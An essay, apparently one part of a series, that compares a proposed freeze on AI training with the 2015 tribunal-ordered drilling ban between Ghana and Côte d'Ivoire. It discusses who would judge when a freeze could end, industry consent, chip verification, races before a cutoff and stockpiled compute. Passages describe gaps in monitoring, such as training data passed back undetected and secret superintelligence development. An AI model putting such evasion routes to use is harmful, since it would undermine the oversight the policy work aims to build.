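*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have employee-like access. This arrangement is stricter than the 2015 order, which left Ghana to monitor itself.

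The reply is good, but the conditions would be hard to apply. An auditor would have to decide which tasks count as AI research, and the same model might repair both a payroll program and training code. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to make the distinction.

The nine-month rule has another problem under a complete freeze. If nobody trains new models, all existing ones will be old enough within nine months, and companies could then use any of them for research. A long freeze would instead need a fixed ceiling on the capability of research models, which the group mentions as an alternative.

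### A judge and an end date

The drilling ban was to last until the judgment. When Kosmos announced the order in April 2015, the Ghana News Agency reported that the company expected the final decision in late 2017. Companies could plan around that date, and the decision came in September 2017. The judges also knew what they had to decide and had a method for deciding it.

A training freeze has no boundary ruling to wait for, so someone has to specify what would justify ending it. Amodei wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk. This is also a reason to keep existing models running during a freeze, at least for the researchers who study them. But Amodei's argument doesn't provide a test for when enough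 time has passed.

Under one of the AI Futures Project's proposals, a company could keep developing AI as long as outside assessors judged its risk of causing an existential catastrophe to be below a limit. The group's example limit is 1% a month, which it admits is in one sense enormously high. The assessors would act like judges, but they have no settled method comparable to drawing an equidistance line, and the group expects companies to press them for favourable answers.

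In the United States, nobody yet has that role. President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a safety accord in September 2026, but it is voluntary (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026). Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. A court could fill part of the gap, as the nonprofits that sued in November hope, but it would rule on whether companies had broken California law, not on when training is safe.

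Two governments would find it even harder to agree on a judge. The AI Futures Project has also published Plan A, in which the United States and China pause new training runs together and later resume under joint rules. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan details how each side could see and even destroy the other's computing power, but includes almost nothing on how the two would make decisions.

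### Consent

Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire had both accepted the chamber's authority before it made the order. A company does not have to consent to its own country's laws, so a national freeze could do without such agreement. Industry support would still make a freeze easier to enforce, but there is more support in the industry for slowing down than for halting. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Anthropic has said the world should have the option to "slow or temporarily pause" development, as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. But in November 2026 Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, and proposed speed limits instead.

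Even if all the leading companies agreed to a freeze, many chips would remain outside the agreement. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The owners of the rest would also have to accept the freeze, or governments would have to watch them.

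### What an outsider can see

A training run is harder to spot from outside than a drilling rig, even with satellite images. An analyst quoted in The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude* says scattered computing is far harder to track than nuclear facilities.

Outsiders can observe drilling more easily than AI training, but the difference is smaller than it first appears. Anyone could have seen that rigs were working at TEN in 2015, but Côte d'Ivoire learned what the crew had done at NT07 only from the companies' reports. A rig can drill a new well or complete an old one, just as a chip can train a model or run it, and in both cases an outsider needs internal records to tell which is happening.

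Chips do have one advantage for inspectors, which is that only a few companies can design them. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes the very specific supply chain behind them as a significant source of leverage. Under Plan A, as *Introducing Plan A* explains, the United States and China would use that leverage to jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all the existing ones and keep them in data centres that both sides audit.

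*Executive summary: AI 2040 (Plan A)* says that Plan A would probably rely on inference-only verification during the pause, in which inspectors would confirm that chips were only running existing models. This is simpler than measuring the size of each training run, because any training would be a breach. Inspectors would still miss a customer who used a model to generate training data and passed it back to the developer. The summary also warns that the risk of someone secretly building superintelligence grows with the length of the pause.

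The AI Futures Project thinks auditors inside the companies and government penalties would be enough for a short American freeze. An agreement between governments that distrust each other would need much more, including monitoring equipment that neither could tamper with.

### A rush before the cut-off

Côte d'Ivoire filed its request 57 days before the chamber made its order, and nothing stopped Ghana from drilling in the meantime. Congress would probably take longer to pass a law, and AI companies would know about it in advance.

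No government has yet announced a date after which AI companies must stop training, so there is no direct evidence of how companies would react. Their incentives would depend on whether the rule exempted runs already under way. If it did, as the 2015 order exempted wells already begun, each company would gain by starting the largest run it could on the last day. If all runs had to stop, a company would gain only from runs it could finish in time.

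If a training run would take 100 days on half of a company's chips, the company could finish in about 50 days by moving every chip to training, provided the run scaled well. Two months' notice of a freeze would then be enough to finish the run, if the company was willing to cut off its customers for most of that time and leave little time for safety testing.

The chips that serve customers are a large reserve, and a deadline would make it more attractive to use them for training. A rush could therefore increase training even though the companies are already in what Karpf describes as an outright race for market share and investment.

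Lawmakers could remove much of the incentive to rush into new runs by dating the freeze from the day they announced it. A company would then have to delete, or at least not use, any model from a run it began after that day. This would work only if someone had recorded which runs were already under way, which is a good reason to put auditors in place before debating a freeze.

A different kind of stockpiling could continue after the cut-off. The AI Futures Project warns that companies might generate large amounts of training data during a pause and use it as soon as the pause ends.

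### Computing power that builds up

After a long freeze on training, companies might have far more chips than when it began, and they could use them all at once. The AI Futures Project calls this excess computing power "dry tinder". There was no similar fleet of rigs waiting offshore when the drilling ban ended.

Suppose the number of chips doubles each year (an invented figure) and better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year (the estimate cited in the MIRI draft treaty). After a two-year freeze, the largest possible training run would be equivalent to one with 2² × 3² = 36 times as much computation before the freeze. Without a freeze, developers would have made the same increase in smaller steps and could have tested models along the way. The true figure would probably be lower, because a freeze would give companies less reason to buy chips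 and less opportunity to test new methods.

Sparing existing systems makes this problem worse. Customers' payments would keep funding new chips throughout the freeze, and chips that run existing models can quickly be switched to training new ones. A complete shutdown would leave much less money for new chips, but it would hurt users severely.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI development would be without a pause. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares two cases. If uncontrolled development were 99% likely to cause human extinction, a faster race after a failed pause could hardly raise the risk. If the risk were 10%, and a shortage of computing power was keeping AI from improving itself very quickly, the stockpile could remove that limit and raise the risk dramatically. People who think the risk is moderate therefore have more reason to fear a pause that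 ends badly than people who think extinction is almost certain.

Plan A deals with the stockpile through "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", under which either country could destroy the other's chips if the agreement broke down, but would lose its own as well. The AI Futures Project considers this less important for a purely American pause, which it thinks could last only a year or so.

Lifting the freeze gradually would be less drastic. If the limit on training runs doubled every three months, a 36-fold increase would take a little over five doublings, or about 16 months. The chamber did not need to do this because Tullow could drill only as fast as its rig allowed.
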